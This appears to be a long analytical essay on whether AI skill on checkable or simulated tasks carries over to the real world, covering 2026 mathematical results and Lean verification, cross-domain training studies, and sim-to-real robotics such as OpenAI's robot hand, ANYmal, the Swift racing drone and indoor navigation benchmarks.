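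One of these manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2, on November 20.

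OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 26. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's proof covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture only in 2025.

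*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four. Mentions are a rough guide to importance, but no plausible change to the ranking would remove so large a difference.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved only 28 months after AlphaProof's silver medal. Anyone who took the medal as a sign that research mathematics would soon follow was right about both the direction and the timing. This is the strongest case for forecasting from benchmarks.

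### Formal search and ordinary-language reasoning

The explanation that began with Lean fits only some of these results. AlphaProof and the agents that worked on the Erdős problems searched inside Lean, which checked every attempt. The most famous proofs of 2026 were put into Lean only after the arguments had been found. When an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten long-standing problems in the summer, it found the arguments first. People then prepared manuscripts with its help, and it translated the proofs into Lean only after that, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI had the argument for the local smoothing proof on October 18 and the Lean version the next day. A Lean version of the Riemann proof also followed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed.

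In these cases Lean confirmed an argument that already existed. It may also have helped during training, but OpenAI did not describe how it trained the model in its announcement of the October results. Perhaps the model trained on problems with checkable answers and the skill carried over to long proofs in ordinary language. That would be the kind of transfer Cotra had in mind when she asked what a system could learn from games and code. Or perhaps OpenAI rewarded whole proofs, with Lean or another model grading them, in which case mathematics is a checkable task on which the model trained heavily. The two accounts imply quite different things about law or management, and the published evidence is not enough to tell which is correct.

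The kinds of theorem involved are weak evidence that the models did not mainly learn to search for objects that a program can test. A counterexample, a single object that breaks a proposed rule, is often easy for a program to recognise, so a system that relied on quick automatic scoring should find many. Yet Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

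### What a Lean check covers

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, as *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The blog estimates that about 45% of the October papers included Lean code.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone still has to check that it is the intended statement. Xena illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement in the code is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a solution. Someone who knows Lean would notice this quickly, but a mistake would be harder to notice in the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original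 proof ran to thousands of pages. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of it, but the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

Some Lean code covers less than the paper it accompanies. Xena found that the code does not state the paper's main result for about 38 of the 290 October theorems with code, and OpenAI never said that it did. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough for the disproof. The accompanying manuscripts also state that infinitely many exist.

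A gap can remain even here, when someone translates what they mean into a formal statement. It is much smaller than the gap between a driving simulator and a road, and an expert can usually close it by reading the statement. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) agrees that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally, but warns that a rushed attempt to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

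### From theorem to application

A checked proof is the finished product for a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but most other people need something built on it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but the improvement is so slight that Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the 7/8 theorem as "none", because the algorithms it would make fully reliable have fast versions that are already reliable enough.

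Aaronson expects practical value later, if people come to understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. A model can finish a proof in an afternoon, but a specialist might need weeks to absorb a 199-page paper, and there are hundreds of papers to read.

Cryptography is the main exception, because an attack on a code matters as soon as it exists. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 searching for cryptographic weaknesses with its model Claude Mythos Preview and found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published. Withdrawing HAWK was easy because nobody was using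 it yet. Replacing a system that banks and governments already rely on takes much longer, because a large amount of software has to be changed.

### Does training on mathematics and code help with other tasks?

If training on checkable tasks makes a model better at everything, its success in mathematics is some evidence of how well it will do work that no program can score. Several groups have tested whether the gains transfer by training a language model in one domain and measuring its performance in others.

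*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) defines a transferability index:

TI = (relative gain on other tasks ÷ relative gain on mathematics) × 100

The score is a model's improvement on other tasks as a percentage of its improvement in mathematics. A model that improves by 50% in mathematics and 20% on other reasoning tasks scores 40, and one that gets worse on the other tasks scores below zero. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. This may be because reinforcement learning adjusts a model on its own answers and so disturbs its other abilities less.

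Whether training in one domain improves performance in another depends on both domains. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training on some tasks helped with unseen tasks of the same type in every category tested. Transfer between categories is less consistent. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on puzzles improved mathematics but not coding. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small model on several domains separately, and its mathematics score rose by about 20 percentage points whichever domain it was trained on. Performance on science questions benefited less from training in other domains, while performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly when the model was trained on logic and puzzles.

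The result for mathematics shows that many kinds of practice improve a model's mathematics. Forecasters need to know the reverse, whether practice in mathematics improves performance on other tasks. The other kinds of practice likely helped because the model had already read a great deal of mathematics before this training, so almost any practice in careful reasoning helped it use that knowledge.

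These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and transfer may well improve with scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still called the extent of transfer "actively debated". The tests were also automatically scored benchmarks, so even a high transferability index would not show that practice on proofs helps a model negotiate a contract.

Trends among the leading models bear on arguments, such as Dwarkesh Patel's, that AI research will soon follow mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. On three of them, progress became about two to three times as fast when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it is also a programming test. It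 gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

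## Robot hands, walking robots and racing drones trained in simulation

Unlike a proof that Lean accepts during training, which is already finished, a policy that succeeds in simulation may make the real robot fall over, because the simulator only approximates the robot's body and surroundings. Still, sim-to-real transfer, the use in the physical world of behaviour learned wholly or mostly in a simulator, has worked very well for some robots. Four-legged robots learned to cross mud and snow after practising on simulated ground that contained neither. A robot hand also learned to turn a Rubik's cube, but it usually failed on the hardest scrambles and never left the laboratory.

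### What a simulator gets wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reality gap into many smaller gaps with different causes, though roboticists often talk about it as if it were one thing.

Some differences between simulation and reality involve sensing. Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion that comes from reading an image line by line. Many simulators also add random error of a fixed size to every measurement, whereas a real depth camera gets less accurate with distance and loses data around the edges of objects.

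Other differences between simulation and reality concern actuation, the step from a command to a movement. A simulated motor usually delivers the requested force at once, while a real one lags, has slack in its gears and weakens as the battery drains. Manufacturers also build in filters and safety limits that alter commands before they reach the motor, and often don't let customers inspect them.

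Contact physics is particularly hard to simulate. When a finger presses on an object, both surfaces deform, and they may stick, slip or separate from one moment to the next. Modeling this accurately takes a lot of computation, so most simulators use rigid shapes that touch at a few points. Delays also cause trouble, because a real robot needs time to read its sensors, compute an action and send it, and by then the object may have moved.

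Reinforcement learning tends to make these errors worse, because it reinforces any behavior that raises the score. If a simulator allows a grip that is impossible in reality, the robot may well learn to use it.

### Methods for carrying a skill over

One remedy is to record the real machine's movements and adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays until the simulated movements match. Sometimes no setting produces a match, for instance because the simulator treats a flexible part as rigid. Engineers can then train a network to predict the simulator's errors and use it to correct the simulator's predictions.

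Another remedy, domain randomisation, accepts that the simulator is wrong and varies it. The robot practises in thousands of slightly different worlds, with heavier or lighter objects, more or less friction, and different lighting. Training searches for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E_{λ∼P_φ} [ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, λ ) ]

Here λ is a list of simulator settings, such as the mass of a block and the delay before a motor responds. P_φ is the distribution from which the program draws those settings, and φ specifies its limits, for example friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times the measured value. The inner expectation is the policy's average discounted reward in one simulated world, and the outer one averages over all the worlds. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world should amount to one more variation of the simulator. But the formula contains no term for the real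 world, so a high J(π) cannot show that the ranges were wide enough. Engineers have to judge that or try the policy on a robot.

Randomising simulated training images can greatly reduce a network's error on real ones. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network to work out a cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomised images, its average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, about the same as random guessing. With randomised images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

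Randomisation caused the slightly worse score in simulation, because a policy that has to cope with every plausible block can't be ideal for any one of them. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, tried to recover some of the loss by adding a network that estimates properties such as mass and friction from the robot's recent movements. On a real robot arm pushing a box to a target, policies that used this estimate did better than those trained with ordinary domain randomisation. The best way to train the estimator differed between tasks.

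Engineers can also use information that is available in a simulator but that no robot could sense, such as the exact shape of the ground under each foot. They first train a teacher policy that receives this information, which makes learning much easier. Then they train a student policy to copy the teacher using only the readings available on the real robot.

A robot can also adapt to the real world after it leaves the simulator. It may adjust through a memory built into its policy, with the network unchanged, or engineers may keep training it on real data. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems should keep learning throughout their use because parts wear out and new situations arise. They mention a grasping system for which simulation cut real attempts from 580,000 to 5,000. They also cite OpenAI's cube-turning hand as evidence that policies transferred from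 simulation still need real-time data. But the hand adjusted through its memory as it worked, so it is weak evidence that a robot has to keep training.

### OpenAI's robot hand

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 independent joint movements. It went on sale in 2005, but by 2018 few people used it because it was difficult to control. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI taught the hand to turn a block using only simulated practice. OpenAI used the same training system that had produced its *Dota 2* program.

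Each trial started with a block on the hand's palm. The hand had to rotate the block to within about 23 degrees of a target orientation, and then it received a new target. The trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes. The hand sat in a cage where 16 motion-capture cameras tracked its fingertips. In some tests these cameras also tracked the block, and in others a neural network located the block using images from three ordinary cameras.

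OpenAI varied the simulated block's size by up to 5%, its mass by up to 50% and the friction by up to 30%. It also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. With motion capture tracking the block, the median number of successes was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand. A policy trained without randomisation had a median of zero on the real hand.

Randomisation made learning much slower. The hand needed about 3 years of simulated practice to learn the task in a single simulated world and about 100 years in the randomised ones. Running on 6,144 processor cores, the simulation generated 100 years of experience in about 50 hours. Policies with a memory of the last few seconds reached a median of 13 on the real hand, compared with 3 or 4 for policies without one. The memory seemed to help by capturing information about the object in the hand. After five seconds of simulated handling,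 researchers could correctly tell from the network's internal state 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

The ten real trials varied widely around the median, from 1 success to 50. The hand managed only a few rotations of a sphere. Sometimes the edge of an object caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. Robot breakages slowed the experiments, and repairs often changed how the hand behaved. OpenAI did not use the fingertip touch sensors because their readings depended on conditions such as air pressure and temperature, which would have been hard to simulate.

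For the Rubik's cube, standard software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to carry out the moves. OpenAI used a program to choose how widely to randomise each setting in the simulation. Training began in one simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. The program widened a setting's range when the policy did well at the edge of it, and narrowed the range when the policy did badly there. By the end, simulated gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

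Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on the same scramble:

| Randomisation and training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Success at 15 face rotations | Success at 26 face rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by hand, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
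| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

No cube needs more than 26 quarter-turns and almost all need fewer, so the best policy's success rate on a typical scramble is probably between 20% and 60%. Each row reports only ten trials, so 20% means two successes. The best result took about 13,000 simulated years of practice, run over several months on 920 machines. OpenAI trained both networks only on simulated data, but it recorded the real hand's movements to calibrate the simulator.

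The team also reran its 2018 block-turning policy on the updated hand. Its real median fell from 13 successes to 2, presumably because the hardware had changed. A customer using such a hand might face the same problem after every repair. The new training method was much more robust and reached a median of 42. The policies differed little in simulation, where three with real medians of 1, 13 and 42 all averaged between 42 and 47 successes.

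The later robot hand in *DeXtreme* (2022) also learned to turn objects in simulation, but it worked in an open laboratory without a cage. By then OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said in 2021 that it had done so because progress was much faster in areas with plenty of data. OpenAI later returned to robotics, but its cube-turning hand did not become a product.

### ANYmal learns to walk

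ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, built at ETH Zurich. Its motors drive the joints through springs, which protect it from impacts but make its movements hard to predict. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used data from the real robot to model the motors. They moved its legs in a wide range of patterns, pushed it by hand, and recorded the commands and the resulting forces. Recording all 12 motors 400 times a second gave them over a million samples in less than four minutes. They trained a small network to predict each motor's force from its recent movements, then inserted the network into an otherwise conventional simulator.

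The real robot walked when the team trained its policy with the motor model learned from the four minutes of data. It could not take a single step without falling when they used idealised motors or a hand-built motor model that they had spent more than a week tuning. With the learned model, a policy trained for speed reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions in the test, including one where it lay almost upside down.

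Each training session took at most 11 hours on an ordinary PC with one graphics card. The policies then worked on the real robot for more than three months without retraining, even though the team added about two kilograms of equipment and replaced one motor unit with another whose spring was three times as stiff. The hand's policy, by contrast, deteriorated when its hardware changed.

The 2019 robot walked on flat ground. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, extended the method to rough terrain by training two controllers, a teacher and a student. The teacher received data on the shape of the ground, the friction and the forces on each foot. The student had no cameras and relied on joint positions and a motion sensor in the robot's body. As the student walked in simulation, it learned to reproduce the teacher's actions and internal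 summary of the terrain, which the student had to infer from its recent movements. When the researchers trained the student without the teacher, it failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time.

The simulator contained only hard ground, shaped into hills, steps and similar obstacles, and it made the terrain more difficult as the robot improved. The real robot crossed mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water without further training. It also carried a 10-kilogram load, almost a quarter of its own weight, though it had never carried one in simulation. Lee and colleagues then entered two robots in a search contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which banned physical help for the machines. The controller completed four 60-minute missions without a failure.

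The robot learned to walk through mud without anyone simulating mud, which a sceptic could reasonably have thought impossible before these experiments. The policy did not need an accurate model of each kind of ground because it had learned to recover when the robot's feet moved unexpectedly. It still had obvious limits. For example, a robot without cameras cannot see the edge of a cliff and will walk off it if commanded to.

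### From the laboratory to inspection rounds

ANYbotics, a company that grew out of the ETH Zurich work, sells ANYmal to operators of industrial plants. Boston Dynamics put its own four-legged robot, Spot, on general sale in 2020. Customers' robots now routinely walk regular routes through factories, power stations and chemical plants, reading gauges and looking for leaks and overheating equipment.

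Both companies first sold their robots with controllers that engineers had designed by hand, and later added reinforcement learning in simulation. A better controller could reach customers as a software update, much as AlphaDev's sorting routine could replace an older one. Commercial use therefore came only a few years after the 2019 experiment, but those years don't include the work of building a reliable robot, finding customers and fitting the machine into their maintenance routines.

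Narayanan told Cotra that a real-world skill developed mostly in a lab would count against the speed-limit thesis. ANYmal's walking comes close to being such a skill. Its training needed a few minutes of real motor data, and the robot coped with surfaces that nobody had simulated. Narayanan could fairly reply that the thesis concerns tasks that are hard to simulate, and that walking proved easier than people had thought. But that makes the thesis less useful for forecasting, because people did not know in advance that walking was one of the easy tasks.

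An inspection robot also avoids most of the difficulties a hand faces. Normally only its feet touch anything, and the ground usually doesn't move. If a foot slips, the robot can take another step, whereas a hand that loses its grip may drop the object. The robot inspects things by moving a camera to the right place, which it can do without picking anything up.

### Swift and the racing drones

In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from their drone and fly through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. Autonomous drones first raced each other in 2016. *AlphaPilot*, a paper on a 2019 contest with a $1 million grand prize, describes autonomous drones as still far behind human pilots in speed and robustness. The contest's two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to finish the course.

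*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that beat human champions using only its own sensors and computer. One part of the system estimates the drone's position using a camera, a motion sensor and a network that recognises the gates. A second network, trained in simulation, decides how to fly. It was rewarded for moving towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, which made the position estimates more accurate.

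Kaufmann and colleagues first trained the flying policy in an ordinary simulator. They then flew the drone with that policy on the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its actual position. They compared these recordings with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own estimates to model the errors in both, then added the errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. This required only a small amount of flight data, but the data came from the track where the races took place.

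The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Three champions practised on it for a week and then raced Swift over three laps:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is too close to even to prove that it was the better racer, but its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift had no data on its opponent's position, so it flew just as aggressively when it had a comfortable lead.

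Swift had the advantage of reacting in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and it could measure its own acceleration. The pilots had cameras that refreshed four times as often, and they were much more adaptable. They could carry on after a crash and cope with changes in the light, either of which could make Swift fail.

Later races tested autonomous drones outside their developers' own arenas. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous championship in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human champions in a knockout contest. It used a single forward-facing camera and, like Swift, had learned to fly in simulation. Swift's success therefore probably did not depend entirely on a carefully prepared track.

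About seven years passed between the first autonomous drone race and a win over champions, even though the final training happened in software. Racing is also an end in itself, rather like Go. Commercial drones were already surveying land and inspecting structures at low speed, and flying faster would help some of those businesses by extending the drones' range. But a customer would also want a drone that works in changing light and in places where nobody has recorded its errors beforehand.

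### Hands that learn from people

Walking robots learned in simulation, but many developers of robot arms and hands turned to human demonstrations. An operator guides the robot through a task, often by remote control, and a network learns to imitate the recorded movements. Google's RT-1, released in 2022, learned from about 130,000 demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and the model could fold laundry and clear tables.

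Ten thousand hours is a little over a year of continuous operation, compared with 13,000 simulated years for OpenAI's hand. π0 still learned a much wider range of skills, because its demonstrations covered many tasks and it was built on a model that had already learned from images and text on the internet. The hand had practiced with only one object. Years of experience are therefore a poor measure of how much a robot has learned.

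Demonstrations also solve the problem of specifying success, which simulation leaves open. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. Even if every movement goes to plan, the cup may be dirty, so the robot needs a separate way to check. A person giving a demonstration can stop when the cup is clean. But each demonstration takes someone's time, and so does resetting the scene after a mistake.

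### Humanoids and manipulation robots in 2026

Robots that pick up objects were already doing paid work in warehouses, where arms with suction cups or simple grippers sort parcels and move goods between bins. These jobs suit robots because they can stay in one place, the objects are mostly rigid, and they can usually retry a failed pick. The general household or factory work that many humanoid companies have promised is quite different.

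The clearest case of paid humanoid work is also in a warehouse. Since 2024 the logistics company GXO has paid to use Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, to carry plastic containers at a site near Atlanta. Agility reported in November 2025 that the robots there had moved more than 100,000 containers. The job involves only one kind of movement with one kind of object.

Other well-known projects are closer to pilots. Figure's humanoids spent about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina placing sheet-metal parts for welding. The company said they had loaded more than 90,000 parts by the time it retired them in favour of a newer model. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in the company's factories. The same month, Boston Dynamics and its owner Hyundai presented a production version of the humanoid Atlas, which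 they planned to use in a car plant to sort parts from 2028 and assemble components from 2030.

Robots for the home depend even more on people. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said that human operators could guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. A customer might find such a robot useful, but a sale would not show that it can do the work alone.

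In October 2026 Gao and colleagues still listed generalisation, recovery from mistakes, safety and reliable tracking of a task's progress among the field's open problems. A robot may recognise a new cup but be unable to grip it, and a movement that works for one arm may be impossible for another. The research therefore fits the pattern of the contracts, in which robots are first used for paid work where little changes from hour to hour.

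### The dispute over robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". That is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable body of data exists for robot movements. Videos show what people do but do not record the forces or exact three-dimensional motions. A person controlling a robot remotely produces only an hour of data for each hour of work. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking and acrobatics but thinks it has helped much less with skilled use of robot hands.

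Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoids would not learn dexterity from videos of people, because so much of human skill depends on what the hand feels. A person's palm and fingers contain about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips struggle with simple tasks such as lighting a match. Cameras and microphones capture what people see and hear, but engineers have no established way to record touch in similar detail.

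OpenAI's experiments give Brooks some support, since the team left out the hand's touch sensors because it could not simulate them well. But they also show that a robot can do more without touch than one might expect, since the hand turned a cube using only the positions of its fingertips and the cube. It needed a cage full of cameras to get those positions, and its success rate dropped sharply when it had to track the cube's faces by camera. A camera would have even more trouble with a key at the bottom of a bag.

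The best argument for simulation comes from ANYmal, a walking robot whose policy handled real mud after training in a simulator that didn't model it. Perhaps a robot hand could likewise handle cloth or fruit after practising with a wide enough range of simpler objects. Simulators can now run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, which makes this practice fast. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that the aim is to reduce the loss of performance on real robots, and that many simulator errors may cause no such loss. But a walking robot can treat most surprises as a disturbance to its balance, while a hand often has to respond differently to each one, because squeezing harder may save a slipping cup but crush a strawberry.

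Developers can also combine real and simulated data. Some programs generate many simulated variations from a few human demonstrations. In several experiments, robots trained on both kinds of data have done better than robots trained on only one. Aljalbout and colleagues think this approach could greatly increase the supply of data for large robot models. But they are unsure how far it can go, because the work of making each simulated task realistic may limit how many tasks developers can simulate.

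A more ambitious idea is to learn the simulator itself. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and an action. Because it can learn from recordings of the real world, it might reproduce effects that engineers don't know how to specify. At present, world models need a great deal of data, accumulate small errors over long predictions, and often fail in unfamiliar surroundings. One trained on video would also have the problem that Brooks describes. Gao and colleagues point out that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the hand uncertain. This objection becomes much weaker if engineers can add enough recordings of force and touch.

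Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, does this with parcel-sorting machines. In earlier research, Goldberg used millions of simulated examples to train a network to choose grasps. He thinks simulation can help make a robot ready for its first job, where it can collect the data that the simulator lacked. This approach suits parcel sorting because dropping a box does little harm. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed would have to be far more reliable before it could start collecting data this way.

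## Indoor navigation robots: testing whether simulator scores predict real ones

Researchers who trained robot hands, walking robots and drones in simulation mostly wanted to know whether a policy would still work in the real world. A developer choosing among several policies also needs to know whether the one that scores highest in simulation will do best on a real robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* by running nine navigation systems in a real room and in a digital copy of it.

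### Nine systems in a room and its copy

The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine with a camera. It had to reach a point a given distance and direction away without a map, and a trip succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its target. The researchers arranged tall cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator of building interiors.

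All nine systems were trained by reinforcement learning in Habitat, each for 500 million steps in scans of other buildings. They differed in their sensors and training settings. Each system made the same five trips in each layout, three times in the real room and three times in simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated runs less than a minute.

To compare the two sets of scores, Kadian and colleagues used what they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

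SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here sᵢ is system i's score in simulation, rᵢ is its score in the real room, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the systems. A system that scores above average in both settings, or below average in both, raises the total. The result is 1 if the scores fall on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if the simulated scores don't predict the real ones.

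With the settings from Habitat's 2019 public contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the systems succeeded on almost every simulated trip, but their real success rates varied widely. The researchers also measured path efficiency, which gives a successful trip less credit the further its route exceeds the shortest one. The correlation for efficiency was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of systems ranked in the opposite order in reality.

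Collisions caused much of the trouble. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as characters do in many video games, so training reinforced policies that scraped around corners. The real robot stopped when it touched something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so the recorded route could cut through a wall and appear shorter than any possible path.

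Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The version with sliding off and no movement error matched the real results best. Its correlation with them rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for efficiency, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. The system with the best real efficiency had also led under the contest settings, but only by 0.81 to 0.80 over two systems that did much worse in the real room. In the adjusted simulator, it led by 0.70 to 0.64.

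These higher figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the settings that gave the best match for these nine systems in this room. They did not repeat the real trials with new systems or in another building. Oddly, a simulator with perfectly accurate wheels matched the real robot best, and the researchers suspect that their model of movement error was wrong. The evidence about sliding is stronger because they could see how it produced false shortcuts. On a large collection of scanned buildings, one system trained with sliding had an efficiency of 0.66 with sliding allowed and 0.35 without it.

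### What a high correlation can hide

A robot's scores in a simulator can correlate strongly with its real-world scores and still be very misleading about how well it works. The scores below are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a team builds five navigation systems, one after another, and tests each in a simulator, a real office and a real hospital.

| System (invented scores) | Success in simulator | Success in office | Success in hospital |
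|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| D | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| E | 90% | 50% | 40% |

In the office, the simulator ranks all five systems correctly and the correlation is exactly 1, but every simulated score is 40 points too high. A customer who needed 90% success would think system E was ready, although it fails on half its real trips. The team could subtract 40 points from each score, but only after running enough real trials to discover the error. If the pattern continued, a later system would reach 100% in the simulator and 60% in the office, and the simulator could not measure any further improvement.

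In the hospital, progress stops at system C, perhaps because the building has glass doors and the simulator has none. Systems D and E gain another 20 points in simulation but perform no better in the hospital. The correlation between simulated and real scores is still 0.82, about the same as Kadian's figure after the adjustment, because the first two improvements carried over. A forecaster who extended the simulated trend would predict further real-world progress after it had stopped.

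### Realism and the kind of system

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that for some tasks a simpler simulator works better than a more realistic one. The researchers trained policies to steer the four-legged robot Spot to a given point in an unfamiliar building. The detailed simulators calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple version left out the legs. Once a second, the policy chose a speed and direction, and the program moved the robot directly to the resulting position.

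In a real office lobby, policies trained in the simple simulator completed all 15 of their trips, while those trained in the detailed simulators completed 40% or 67%, depending on the simulator. One reason was that the simple simulator ran faster. In a comparison using a smaller robot, it provided 500 million steps of practice in three days, while the detailed one provided 50 million in seven. The other reason was that policies trained in the detailed simulators adapted to the quirks of the simulated legs. With the same small robot, a policy that succeeded on 50% of trips in one detailed simulator succeeded on only 22% in another.

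Leaving the legs out of the simulation worked because Spot comes with a reliable walking controller, so the policy only had to decide where to go. Truong and colleagues accept that a policy that controls the legs directly, or handles objects with fingers, needs detailed physics. ANYmal's walking policy, for instance, depended on an accurate model of the motors.

A simulator may also predict real performance well for one design and badly for another. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three systems that had all scored between 77% and 81% in simulation, using a robot that searched six unfamiliar homes for things such as a couch or a toilet. In 60 real trips each, two of the systems succeeded 90% and 80% of the time, and the third 23%. The two successful systems built a map from what the camera saw and planned a route on it. The third went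 directly from images to movements, and it did worse because real images differed too much from simulated ones.

Before choosing that third system, the researchers tried four versions of it in one of the homes. The versions scored 77%, 71%, 61% and 48% on the simulated benchmark, and 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% in ten real trips each, a correlation of about −0.97. The changes that lowered the simulated score, such as learning to recognise objects from real photographs, helped in the real home. Ten trips is a small sample, but choosing by simulated score would have selected a version that failed on all ten of its real trips.

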